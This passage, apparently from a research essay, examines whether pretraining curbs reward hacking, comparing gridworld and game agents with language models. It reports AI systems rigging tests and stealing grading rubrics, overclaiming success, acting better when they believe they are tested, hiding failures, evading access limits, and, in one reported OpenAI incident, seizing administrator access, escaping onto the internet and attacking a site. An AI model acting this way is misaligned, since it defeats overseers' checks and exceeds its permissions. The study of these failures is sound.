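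Most of the agents in that set also stayed close to human play, which favoured Diplodocus, but the tournament results support the same conclusion. The anchor's effect is harder to judge. Diplodocus modelled the other players as staying fairly close to human play, but after the first turn it applied only a very weak penalty to its own departures from human play. Much of its advantage may therefore have come from predicting people correctly rather than from playing like them. The KL penalty in language-model training restrains only the model's own behaviour, so we shouldn't expect it to bring the same benefit.

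DORA wasn't reward hacking either. Its reward was the real score, and it did badly because it hadn't learned how people play.

### A game agent trained like a language model

Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, ran an experiment closer to training on human feedback. They used *Bleeding Edge*, a console game in which players start on a small island and run to one of three "jumppads" that launch them onto the main map. The run takes a good player about 10 seconds. The researchers wanted an agent that would always choose the same pad.

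The researchers first trained a network to imitate 9,875 hours of human play. The resulting agent reached a pad 56% of the time, while an agent that pressed buttons at random never did. Further training on 300 successful runs from the same recordings raised the figure to 89%. The researchers then fitted a reward model to synthetic preferences from a program that favoured runs reaching the chosen pad. After 9,600 episodes of training against this model, the agent reached the left-hand pad almost every time.

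The reward model stayed frozen while the policy trained, and there was no collapse like those in Hero or Montezuma's Revenge. Pretraining could explain this, but each run also got a single score at the end, the policy received only 600 updates, and those updates changed only the last part of the network. Jelley and colleagues didn't need a KL penalty, probably because changing so little of the network kept the policy near its starting point. Nearly all the explanations for the early success of language models apply to this agent too, so we can't use it to determine which of them matters.

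Some agents had no pretraining, but they still learned by imitating the 300 successful runs, so they weren't from-scratch agents in the usual sense. About 20% of their runs failed to reach any pad, compared with about 10% for the pretrained agent. When the pretrained agent missed a pad and hit the wall behind it, it sometimes turned round and came back, although none of the 300 runs included this behavior. The other agents kept running into the wall, much as one CoinRun agent kept jumping against the end of its level. After training on preferences, the pretrained agent did better than an agent of the same size without pretraining when the target was the left-hand pad, but worse when it was the right-hand one. These results varied a lot between runs.

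The agent had trouble learning to reach the right-hand pad because of how it already tended to behave. Only 1% of its successful runs to that pad began at the two starting points on the right. So in half of all episodes, it almost never did what the reward model rewarded, and training had almost nothing to reinforce. After a day of training, it reached the pad only about 40% of the time. The researchers solved this by having the agent imitate its own best-scoring runs before reinforcement learning began. A behaviour that a policy rarely tries is hard to reinforce, whether it is an exploit or what the designers want.

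Jelley and colleagues also varied the prior knowledge built into the reward model. One kind used the pretrained agent's representation of the screen, and it ranked more than 90% of new pairs correctly after about 100 comparisons. Another used a fixed random transformation of the pixels. For the right-hand pad, this second kind became less accurate with more comparisons, falling to about 20%, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers suspect that it had learned to favour short runs from one starting point, because 84% of the successful runs to that pad began there.

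This is the most direct evidence so far that pretraining helps a reward model learn what a preference is about. It probably overstates the benefit, because a fixed random transformation hinders learning more than random initial weights do. The Atari reward models started with random weights but learned their own representation of the screen.

### Language models on the 2017 boards

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Ömer Veysel Çağatan and Xuandong Zhao tested language models on the boards that Leike and colleagues had built for agents trained from scratch. The prompt showed each board as a grid of characters and gave the letter that marked the agent, the four possible moves and a short history of recent positions and moves. It mentioned no goal or reward, because the researchers didn't want the models to recognise a well-known test and imitate good behaviour. Each model played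 100 episodes of up to 50 steps, half the original limit.

In a 50-step boat race, an agent earns 25 points of visible reward whether it completes perfect laps or moves perfectly back and forth, so only the hidden score distinguishes the two.

| Boat | Hidden score | Visible reward |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect laps | 50 | 25 |
| Perfect back-and-forth | 0 | 25 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 48.4 | 24.1 |
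| GPT-5-mini | 12.7 | 9.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −9.1 | −19.9 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct, told to complete laps | 22.0 | 6.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | −14.0 | −19.0 |

Qwen3-235B-Thinking ran almost perfect laps without any instructions. Leike and colleagues wrote in 2017 that an agent should ideally "charitably infer our intentions", and the model's behavior is about as close to that as the board allows. The ring of arrows is a strong hint to a model that has learned what arrows mean. The board has also been public since 2017, so the model may have seen it in training.

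The researchers describe GPT-5-mini as reward hacking, but it seems more likely that the model made some progress round the track and then got stuck. The prompt didn't mention rewards, and the model hadn't been trained on the board, so it had no way to pursue rewards. Its scores don't fit reward hacking either. Going back and forth would have earned a high visible reward and no hidden score, but GPT-5-mini's hidden score was higher than its visible reward. In the episode the researchers use as an illustration, the model stepped on and off a single arrow, but only after step 36.

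More reasoning may have helped. GPT-5-mini's hidden score was 21.2 at its highest effort setting. That is two-thirds higher than 12.7, though Çağatan and Zhao call the two comparable.

They also tested whether the missing instructions were the problem. When they told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9.1 to 22.0. Because the Thinking model scored 48.4 with no instructions, they concluded that the prompt was not the main problem. But that compares two different models, and one instruction took the Instruct model from drifting backwards to almost halfway to a perfect score. Its visible reward was still low with the instruction, so its remaining problem looks like poor steering.

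The two Qwen3 models are the same size and presumably shared their pretraining, yet their hidden scores differed by more than 57 points. Only one of them made good use of whatever pretraining had taught it about arrows and tracks. Giving the Instruct model the same 16,000-token limit for its answers didn't close the gap.

On the absent-supervisor board, GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 points of visible reward but only 13.4 on the hidden function, and the other models showed similar gaps. The hidden function deducts 30 points for crossing a certain tile even when the supervisor is away, which happens in half of the episodes. A model that always crossed would therefore show an average gap of

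30 × 0.5 = 15

and GPT-5-mini's gap was 14.7. Çağatan and Zhao confirm that the models took the short route whether or not the supervisor was there. The agents in 2017 had learned to cross only when it was safe for them. These models simply didn't know that the tile carried a penalty.

Ignorance could also look like good behaviour. On the off-switch board, Qwen3-235B-Thinking took the direct route and left the button alone, as the designers wanted. It had mistaken the cell that might freeze it for an object it could pick up. (Rainbow had also behaved well on this board for a reason that had nothing to do with off-switches.)

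### Rewarding the models

These tests measure only what the models do on an unfamiliar board. To study how models respond to a flawed reward, the researchers trained four smaller ones, Qwen2.5-Instruct with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, using group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). In GRPO, the model makes several attempts from the same starting point, and the algorithm reinforces those that score above the group's average.

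On the boat race, models of every size learned to go back and forth over an arrow. The 7B and 14B models ended with about 22 points of visible reward and a hidden score near 0, although cost led the researchers to stop the 14B run before it converged.

Çağatan and Zhao call this an exploration failure. On their account, the models are competent enough to find a nearby source of reward straight away, so they never try the lap-running policy, which the paper describes as globally optimal. But laps are optimal only according to the hidden score. Suppose that GRPO compares four attempts. One boat runs laps and earns 25, another goes back and forth and also earns 25, and two blunder about and earn 10 each. The average is 17.5. GRPO divides each attempt's distance from the average by the spread of the group, which here is 7.5, and gets

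+1, +1, −1, −1

It reinforces the laps and the back-and-forth equally. A model that explored more and discovered laps would have gained nothing by switching to them.

The tie doesn't fully explain the result, though. A boat that always moved clockwise onto the next arrow, and then tossed a coin to decide whether to continue or go back, would also earn 25 points. Its average hidden score would be 25, because the coin tosses would cancel out and leave 25 clockwise steps. The trained models scored about 0, so they must have gone back nearly every time.

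The four models' behaviour before training suggests a reason. Their hidden scores were between −23 and −29, so on balance they travelled anticlockwise. The reward favours clockwise steps only in the corners, since going forward and going back on an arrow bring the same reward. Training may have corrected the models' behaviour in the corners and left their anticlockwise tendency unchanged everywhere else. The KL formula also predicts this, since equal rewards leave the odds between two behaviours unchanged.

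If this is right, prior behaviour did determine the result, and these models happened to have the wrong habit. The same training would probably have left Qwen3-235B-Thinking running laps, because it was already earning 24.1 of the 25 available points. No one has tried that, or trained the Qwen2.5 models with the goal stated in the prompt. The researchers also did not train a from-scratch agent on their shorter version of the board. The explanation is less certain than the arithmetic, because when two choices are tied, chance differences between attempts can lead to either one.

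After training, hidden scores on the boat race rose by more than 20 points, and the 14B model's hidden score on the absent-supervisor board rose from −62.5 to roughly 25. These gains conflict with the statement in the paper's introduction that reinforcement learning does not improve hidden scores and can make them worse. The gap between visible reward and hidden score did widen, because training raised the visible reward faster.

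### When the reward takes sides

The absent-supervisor board has no tie. The highest-paying policy takes the short way when nobody is watching, for 47 points, and the long way when somebody is, for 41. Its average is

(47 + 41) / 2 = 44

Always taking the long way, as the designers intended, averages 41.

According to Çağatan and Zhao, the models never discovered the long way. This fits two of the three 7B runs, which reached hidden scores of about 10, but not the 14B model, which averaged about 25. An episode in which the agent crosses the tile scores at most 47 − 30 = 17 on the hidden function, so the 14B model must have gone the long way in at least a third of its episodes. If the board gives the same rewards as the original, these were probably episodes with the supervisor present. Like the from-scratch agents in 2017, the largest model seems to have learned to behave well when watched,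 which is what the reward favoured.

The researchers tried several remedies on their boards, including prompts that encouraged exploration, a longer history, finer-grained credit for individual steps and a bonus for varied output. None produced the intended behaviour on this board. This is unsurprising, because each method helps an agent find more reward, and the intended route earns less.

Their explanation works better for another board, where the agent has to cross an island to a goal without falling into the water. The visible reward and the hidden score are identical on this board, and reaching the goal earns about 45 points. The smaller models headed for the water, apparently because they mistook it for the goal. Falling in ended the episode early, which lost fewer points than wandering, so training reinforced the mistake. The models really were missing a much better policy. They might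 have done better without prior knowledge of what the symbols meant, like the people who were shown ice creams in place of spikes.

Better knowledge prevented this mistake. GPT-5-mini scored 46 on the island with no training, and one of the 14B training runs reached about 45, though others did not.

### How much reward would it take?

Prior knowledge made the most difference where the reward did not settle a question, such as what a key is for, which Diplomacy conventions to follow or which way to leave an arrow. A from-scratch agent has to answer such questions arbitrarily, while a model that knows something about people can answer them sensibly, though it can also have bad habits or misread the symbols. Where the reward clearly favoured the unintended behaviour, as with the absent supervisor, the largest model learned that behaviour despite its pretraining.

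Researchers can learn little about how strong a prior is from a perfect tie or a large difference. A better test would start with a model that already runs laps, add a small bonus for going back and forth, and raise the bonus until the model switches. Suppose laps are 100 times as likely as going back and forth before training, and β, the strength of the KL penalty, is 0.5. By the KL formula, a bonus of 1 point per episode would leave laps about 14 times as likely. A bonus of 3 points would make going back and forth about 4 times as likely as laps. A from-scratch agent, which starts with no preference for laps, would need hardly any bonus to switch.

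Even that would test only a hand-written reward. In these experiments, only Jelley and colleagues trained a policy on a learned reward, and a program supplied the preferences used to fit that reward. To find out whether pretraining protects against errors in a reward model fitted to human judgments, researchers would have to train policies with different starting knowledge against the same frozen reward model until at least one found an exploit.

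## Which old failures returned when language models got more reinforcement learning?

Since late 2024, developers have given language models much more reinforcement learning than InstructGPT received, and the models have learned to cheat on some of their tasks. In most of the known cases, a program checks the work, for example by running software tests. These failures are therefore more like that of the boat in CoastRunners, which exploited a flawed scoring rule, than those of the Atari agents that exploited a model of human preferences. Unlike the boat, these models can often describe the task they were supposed to do.

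### Rewards that a program checks

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, released in 2025, are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. In their system card, the document a developer publishes about a new model's training and tests, OpenAI says that reinforcement learning taught the models to refine their thinking, try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. *Reward Hacking in Claude Code RL Training* (Liu and Hu, 2026) describes large-scale reinforcement learning as standard practice for improving the leading language models.

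Much of this training uses checkable rewards, which avoid the errors of a reward model, but the programmer who writes the check can still reward something they didn't want. Suppose a model has to write a function that returns the *n*th prime number, and the tests cover only the first, fifth and tenth primes. A function that stores only the answers 2, 11 and 29 passes every test but can't return any other prime.

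The difficulty of the task affects how strongly training reinforces such a trick. GRPO, the algorithm in the gridworld experiments, compares each attempt's score with the average and spread of scores in its group. In a group of eight attempts, for example, each pass might score 1 and each failure 0.

| Group of eight attempts | Average | Spread | Signal for the cheating attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
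| Hard task: one passes by cheating, seven fail | 0.125 | 0.33 | +2.6 |
| Easier task: four pass honestly, one by cheating, three fail | 0.625 | 0.48 | +0.8 |

GRPO reinforces the honest passes on the easier task just as much as the cheating one. On the hard task, it reinforces only the cheating, and more than three times as strongly as on the easier task. To improve a model, developers have to train it on tasks it often fails, and a flawed check does the most damage on those tasks.

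The tasks have also become longer. A coding agent may read files, run commands and edit a program many times before it gets a score. Some of those commands can access the tests, or a website where someone has published the solution. InstructGPT wrote only single replies, so it had no access to either. Because tasks became longer at the same time as models got more reinforcement learning, we can't tell which change contributed more to the increase in cheating.

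Loops like the boat's do not seem to have returned so far with longer tasks, though we might have expected them to if the single-reply format had been the main protection against them. The recent exploits are mostly shortcuts to a passing result, probably because a test suite usually gives one score at the end, so repeating a step adds nothing to the score.

### Telling the model not to cheat

In June 2025, METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reported that recent models were reward hacking. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces the results of a test in which METR gave o3 the same task with different instructions.

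| Instruction added to the task | Attempts with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods that the task's designer probably intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help Alzheimer's researchers, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

None of these instructions came close to stopping the cheating. The test is too small to conclude that asking for the intended method makes cheating more likely. If METR made 20 attempts with each instruction, the smallest number that gives all of these percentages exactly, then 80% and 95% differ by only three attempts (16 and 19). METR also chose to vary the prompt on a task where o3 was already cheating most of the time, so 80% is not o3's general rate of cheating.

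These results answer an old objection to the gridworld experiments, which was that agents with random weights had no information about what the designers wanted. Here the prompt stated the designers' wishes in plain English, and o3 had learned from its training text what "cheat" means. According to Rogero, models sometimes mention such instructions in their reasoning and still don't follow them.

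OpenAI models have also written out plans to cheat during training, in reasoning that Bowen Baker and colleagues published in 2025. One model considered changing a checking function so that it would always return true. Another, whose reasoning ended with "Let's hack," noticed that the tests only checked whether the program reported success, and planned to skip the real work when the input was empty.

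Such passages don't prove that a model sees what it is doing as wrong. In a 2026 benchmark by Kunvar Thaman, 72% of reward-hacking episodes contained an explicit rationale, but Thaman thinks models often present the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. In the prime-number example, a model might reason that the tests define the task, so a table of three answers completes it. That would misread the request, though a misreading is a less plausible explanation for what o3 did when the prompt forbade shortcuts.

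### Hidden tests and published answers

Most of the 2026 cases in Rogero's report come from tests of coding and research agents. METR found that Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of the MirrorCode test. It used various elaborate methods to steal the grading rubric from the testing software. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests.

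A program that merely contains the expected answers resembles the boat race, because it satisfies an incomplete rule. Changing a checking function so that everything passes is more like using the bucket in the tomato garden, because the agent interferes with the measurement and leaves the work undone. Theorists writing about wireheading had predicted something like this, although the coding models mostly tampered with the test for one task and did not take over the whole process that rewards them.

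Other cases are harder to classify. Cursor, a company that makes coding software, had a language model review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro, a set of real programming problems. The reviewer judged that in 63% of the successful runs, Claude had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. A programmer who finds a published fix for a bug has usually done the job well, but retrieving one counts as cheating here because the test was meant to measure whether the model could solve the problem itself. Much the same objection applied to the bucket in the tomato garden.

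The most serious case began in OpenAI's own systems. For more than two months, its models exploited a piece of internal software. They first used it to pass messages to each other and later had administrator access. OpenAI noticed in early July 2026, when the software crashed. The company revoked the access, fixed the flaws and continued training. Within days the models had found another way to communicate. They then broke out onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their assigned tests.

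The agents trained from scratch could not have done anything comparable. The CoastRunners agent could only steer its boat, and it had no way to change the score directly. These language models had tools that worked on real computers and enough knowledge of software to use them. Much of that knowledge came from pretraining, so in this case pretraining made the exploits worse.

Rogero argues that by continuing the training, OpenAI reinforced cooperation in the search for exploits. That follows if the attempts that used the compromised software scored higher than the others. Alibaba's Qwen team provides some direct evidence of the general effect. It trained a coding model with and without a block on certain uses of GitHub, where the answers to many programming problems are public. Rogero takes the comparison as a sign that successful cheating during training strengthens the tendency to cheat.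 The agents tried to get around the block with other commands.

We can't calculate a failure rate from this collection, or from the list of about 60 cases from 2020. Rogero also works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic, so the selection is unlikely to understate the problem.

Thaman found that reinforcement learning after pretraining was associated with higher rates of reward hacking, but the models also differed in other ways. Rogero points out that a kind of cheating can also occur without reinforcement learning. John Zech and colleagues trained networks on labelled chest scans to detect pneumonia, and the networks learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, because some hospitals had more pneumonia than others. The networks did much worse on unfamiliar scans. This failure is closer to the CoinRun agent's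 than to the boat's, because the labels were correct but the training data failed to separate two things that usually went together.

### Does the model want a high score?

The agent steering the circling boat had no concept of a score, so its behaviour was not evidence against Alex Turner's argument that training with a reward does not usually create a system that seeks reward. Reasoning models, however, have learned about graders and write about them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls this "verbalised metagaming" and defines it as reasoning in the chain of thought about how the model will be graded or rewarded.

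Researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research tested whether such beliefs affect what a model does. They fine-tuned o3 on assumptions about what users, developers and the grading algorithm each prefer, then set the grader's preferences against those of the users and developers. Rogero reports that o3 strongly favoured the grader, and increasingly so as training progressed.

This is some evidence against Turner's position, or at least against extending it to heavily trained reasoning models. He already had doubts about that kind of training. But it isn't evidence of wireheading, because a model that guesses what a grader is looking for and supplies it may have learned to do so out of habit, like a student who has sat many exams, without valuing the grade for its own sake. Someone who relies on the model's work may care less about this distinction than about the result.

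### A habit that spreads

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published an experiment on what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. They trained an experimental model on real coding environments from Claude's development, according to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*. The model learned to reward hack and also began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, though nobody had trained or instructed it to do any of this.

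This case of emergent misalignment is more worrying than a demonstration on an invented task because the environments were real, although the model was an experiment and not a product.

Agents trained from scratch offer no counterpart to the way one bad habit can spread to a language model's other behaviour. The boat that circled the lagoon knew only how to drive in CoastRunners, so its training had no other behaviour to spoil. A language model has read about people who cheat, and in that text they probably do other bad things too. If training mostly selects among characters that a pretrained model can already imitate, as Marks and colleagues suggest, then rewarding a hack may select a dishonest character, along with the rest of that character's behaviour. This explanation is plausible but not established. If it is right, the prior knowledge that made early feedback training so successful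 also allows a single bad habit to spread.

Rogero reports that later feedback training removed the bad behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. The cause may be similar to what happened in CoinRun. If people only see the model chatting, a model that behaves well everywhere gets the same approval as one that behaves well only in chats, so training does not favour the first.

A method called inoculation prompting worked better. Developers tell the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable. The model may still exploit the tests, and developers can still learn which tests are exploitable, but the model is following instructions when it exploits them. Training therefore no longer rewards it for disobeying, and much less of the other misconduct follows.

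The actions and rewards can be the same with or without the permission, yet the model learns something different about how to behave in general. The effect of a reward on a language model evidently depends on how the model interprets the rewarded action. An agent trained from scratch could not have made use of a sentence giving it permission.

Researchers don't really understand why inoculation works, and Jan Dubiński and colleagues found in 2026 that common remedies can hide the misconduct until a particular context triggers it. MacDiarmid and colleagues recommend inoculation as one defence among several.

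### Are the rates falling?

Developers now measure reward hacking before they release a model. One common test gives the model tasks that cannot be done as specified, so a model that appears to succeed has hacked the task. *Reward Hacking*, a digest of published results, reports these figures for two Anthropic models from 2026. Claude Mythos Preview is the newer and more capable of the two.

| Type of impossible task | Instruction | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
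|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | None | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding | Do not hack | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Using a computer's graphical interface | Neutral | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Using a computer's graphical interface | Do not hack | 31.6% | 3.8% |

The newer model hacked less in every row of the table, and telling it not to hack had a much larger effect. Opus 4.6 seems to have hacked more on the computer-use tasks when told not to, as o3 did with one of METR's instructions, but small samples could again be the reason.

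Outside tests of later models suggest that cheating fell further. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026), who tests models with Goodhart Labs, ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on honeypots, which are tasks with a tempting shortcut planted in them. Its cheating rate averaged about 10%, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next most honest model.

Then peralice took a honeypot on which Fable 5.2 did cheat and added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

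| Model | Cheating rate | Rate when told it is a benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

This looks a lot like the absent-supervisor gridworld, but the agents there had learned from experience that they would lose reward for taking the shortcut when the supervisor was present. Nobody has shown why Fable 5.2 behaves differently when it is told about a test. It may have learned that cheating is punished in tests, or it may take the mention of a test as a hint that the shortcut is not allowed.

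The low average is only limited reassurance, because a model that recognises a honeypot may avoid the trap without being more honest elsewhere. Fable 5.2 cheated on a TerminalBench 4.0 task that had exploitable flaws but had not been built as a trap. In some of the honeypots, it also misreported the numbers in its own solutions. peralice concludes that the model lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does, but calls the investigation, which took a couple of days, very tentative.

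Anthropic's own figures point to the same difficulty. The company examined the internal workings of Claude Mythos 5.2 (the same underlying model as Fable 5.2) during automated audits of its behaviour. In 43% of the transcripts, the model treated the situation as a test and this affected a real choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. As cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the company gives little or no estimate of how treating a situation as a test changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

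Some other measures worsened. In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than its recent models, because it more often followed instructions to assert things it knew to be false. The company also raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the estimate was still "low" for Mythos 5.2.

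OpenAI's results are mixed too. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for more serious misalignment as GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,000 simulated tasks for its coding agent Codex. It later expanded its caveats to say that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". Two months after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which its own tests found to be twice as likely to hide coding failures. Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, relays this finding from the news site The New Stack and notes that the site's headline omits which model GPT-6.2 Astra was compared with. The two results don't contradict each other, because a model can hide a failure without gaming a test.

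Recent Claude models have become less likely to cheat by taking planted shortcuts, but the evidence on less obvious forms of cheating shows no clear trend. It is also unclear whether more capable models cheat more, as the larger networks that Pan and colleagues trained often did. Rogero cites three comparisons of language models. Cursor found that more capable models generally cheated more, except for OpenAI's GPT models. ImpossibleBench found the same, except for Claude models, but SpecBench found that more capable models cheated less.

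Those comparisons can't isolate the effect of capability the way Pan and colleagues could by enlarging a network, because developers also change the training from one model to the next. Some developers are trying to remove the problem. Anthropic said in September that it was fixing training environments that reward misconduct, though it expects reward hacking to become harder to reduce as models advance. A second paper from the Qwen team found that penalising particular patterns of hacking during training reduced the problem without eliminating it. Task difficulty also affects the results. Thaman found that some models that did not hack standard tasks started hacking again on harder versions, where an honest attempt is least likely to be rewarded.

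### Persistence on real websites

Models have also misbehaved outside these tests of cheating. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, looked at transcripts of real coding sessions and found that agents often claimed more success than they had achieved. Rogero reports that nearly 2% of the sessions involved flagrant or highly consequential misconduct. The exaggerated claims resemble the simulated hand that only seemed to grasp an object, since in both cases a person would approve of the result without seeing the fault. But the transcripts don't show whether the agents learned to exaggerate from people's approval during training.

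The cause is even less certain for the incidents in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The company sorted them into four groups. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of a web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact and considers them much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it reported in July and September.

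The cases described in detail arose in ordinary work such as searching the web, analysing scientific data and filling in forms, according to a Korean summary, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026). Most were what Anthropic calls persistence, in which Claude could not finish the task as given and worked around the obstacle when it should have stopped. Anthropic thinks clearer prompts about what the model was allowed to do might have prevented some of the failures. It nevertheless turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm its security measures.

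Claude might have learned persistence from training on checkable rewards, which favours a model that finds some way to finish. It might also have been imitating resourceful people, or have misunderstood a vague request. A2C learned to disable the off-switch because doing so earned more reward, and on that board anyone can calculate how much more. No one has published a comparable figure for Claude and a web form.

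On the off-switch board, Rainbow and a Qwen model both left the button alone for reasons that had nothing to do with safety, so the cause can't be reliably inferred from the behaviour alone. To find out where Claude's persistence comes from, Anthropic could give the same blocked tasks to versions of the model saved before and after reinforcement learning, and see whether the later ones go around the obstacle more often.

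## Could more reinforcement learning wear away what pretraining supplies?

Pretraining gives a language model knowledge of what people want and a tendency to behave roughly as people do, both of which agents trained from scratch lacked. A model can keep the knowledge but lose the tendency, as when OpenAI's o3 kept cheating despite instructions in the prompt not to. Developers could make language models more like those earlier agents by starting reinforcement learning from a weaker pretrained model, or by continuing it for so long that the model's original habits no longer matter much.

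Developers are unlikely to return to starting reinforcement learning from random weights. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* that a language model with random weights would hardly ever earn a reward. If it chose each token uniformly at random from 50,000, it would write a particular three-token answer about once in 125 trillion attempts. An Atari agent can earn some reward by acting at random.

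### How much computing goes into reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning's share of training compute was small in early 2025. The Decoder reported an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that training a model to reason typically took between 10^23 and 10^24 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The largest training runs took more than 10^26, so reasoning training took at most 1% as much. These figures come from different models, and some of the reasoning training may have been imitation rather than reinforcement learning.

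At least one company has since used more compute for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. According to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), Cursor disclosed that it did so for its model Composer 1.5, after scaling up reinforcement learning 20-fold on the same pretrained base as before. Composer is a specialised coding model, so this may not be typical of general assistants.

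For the leading general models, the available figures cover total training compute and don't separate reinforcement learning from pretraining. Anthropic said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. backslashN (2026) relayed a clarification, in *backslashN's Shortform*, that this total includes reinforcement learning. A commenter there noted that the largest models could have used more, since the statement covers only "most" of the models.

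Shares of FLOP also understate how long reinforcement learning occupies the chips. Epoch AI assumes that chips run at 15–35% of their peak speed during pretraining but only 5–20% during reinforcement learning, when the model spends much of its time writing attempts. Suppose reinforcement learning accounts for 20% of the arithmetic. At the midpoints of those ranges, the relative chip times are

0.8 / 0.25 = 3.2 for pretraining and 0.2 / 0.125 = 1.6 for reinforcement learning

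so reinforcement learning takes a third of the time.

These figures don't measure how much the model changes. A pass-or-fail mark on a 10,000-token attempt gives the training algorithm at most one bit of information, whereas 10,000 tokens of pretraining text give it 10,000 predictions to correct. Reinforcement learning could therefore use half of a model's training compute while most of the model's behaviour still came from pretraining.

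Pretraining is improving too. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) infers from OpenAI's published data that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training, but that pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports METR's estimate that OpenAI's measure of pretraining has improved four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. The newest models may get more reinforcement learning than earlier ones, but they also start with a stronger prior.

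### Evidence that models stay close

Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that reinforcement learning mainly makes a model favour reasoning it could already produce. Their evidence, as Shen and colleagues describe it, came from pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. When *k* was large, the original models matched or outperformed the trained ones.

Suppose a model solves each of two problems in 10% of its attempts. After training, it solves one of them 90% of the time and the other never.

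| | One attempt | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | almost 100% |
| After training | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is far more reliable on a single attempt than the original model, but it can solve fewer problems when both are given many attempts. If this is typical, reinforcement learning selects from what pretraining supplied and adds little. However, with enough attempts a model can also reach a correct answer through bad reasoning, so pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, may overstate the original model's ability.

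Shenfeld and colleagues found in *RL's Razor* (2025) that models lost less of their other abilities when they learned a new task by reinforcement learning than when they learned it by imitating examples. Of the many ways to do the new task, reinforcement learning tended to find ones close to the original model. This makes sense because it reinforces only what the model itself writes, while imitation can push a model towards text it would never have produced.

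Even the solution closest to the pretrained model may be far from it. To succeed every time, a policy needs a KL divergence from the pretrained model of at least 0.7 on a task that model already solves half the time, but at least 6.9 on one it solves once in a thousand attempts. Developers choose harder tasks as their models improve, so this minimum divergence grows.

### A chess experiment that varied both stages

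Shen and colleagues tested how the two stages interact by training small models to play chess. They pretrained the models on human games from the website Lichess, taught them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then used reinforcement learning to train them on puzzles. A model earned 1 point if every move in its solution was correct and 0 otherwise. The researchers tried 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning.

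Pretraining mattered no less as reinforcement learning increased. Models that predicted human moves better after pretraining also solved more puzzles after reinforcement learning, and the rank correlation between the two rose from 0.93 to 0.99 as the compute for reinforcement learning increased from 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP. If reinforcement learning had been wearing away the effects of pretraining, we would expect the correlation to fall. Models trained on more human games also improved faster. A language model with a billion parameters showed a similar pattern when trained on mathematics.

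This is good evidence that pretraining has a lasting effect on competence. It is much weaker evidence about whether a model keeps behaving as people would like, because people want only the correct answer to a chess puzzle.

For models with 20 million parameters, the share of compute best spent on reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total compute budget grew. If the same holds for much larger language models, developers will have a reason to keep raising that share even if pretraining continues to improve.

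Shen and colleagues also examined how reinforcement learning changed the probability of individual moves. On easy puzzles, it mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three. They offer this as evidence against the view that training only sharpens existing preferences. But a move with a 4% probability comes up about once in 25 attempts, so training had plenty of chances to reinforce it. The result doesn't show that reinforcement learning can find moves the model would almost never try.

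Heavier training can also entrench mistakes without any loophole in the reward. On hard puzzles, training strengthened some wrong moves that the reward never favoured. This may help explain why the larger models hardly improved when they had 16 attempts at each puzzle.

### Evidence that models can move away

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek described in January 2025, went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, without first imitating worked examples of reasoning. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from about 16% to over 70%, but its written reasoning became hard to read and mixed languages. For the next version, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered performance.

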